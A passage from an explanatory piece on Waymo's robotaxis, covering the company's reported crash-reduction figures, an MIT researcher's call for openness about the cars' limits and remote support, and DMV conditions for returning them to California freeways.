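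Waymo has told the public much more about its general safety record. According to Sataua, the company calculates that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. That figure can help someone decide whether to book a ride, but it doesn't help an officer predict what one car will do in the next five seconds. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that companies should be more open about the cars' limits and the people who support them remotely, which would help passengers calibrate their trust. A passenger who knew before the trip that the car sometimes misreads construction zones might at least look for the stop control when the cones appeared.

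According to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the DMV wants proof that Waymo's cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lets them back on freeways. The conditions Potter lists all concern driving, which is where the danger came from. None covers what a car should tell a police officer, a road worker or its own passengers when it gets a construction zone wrong.
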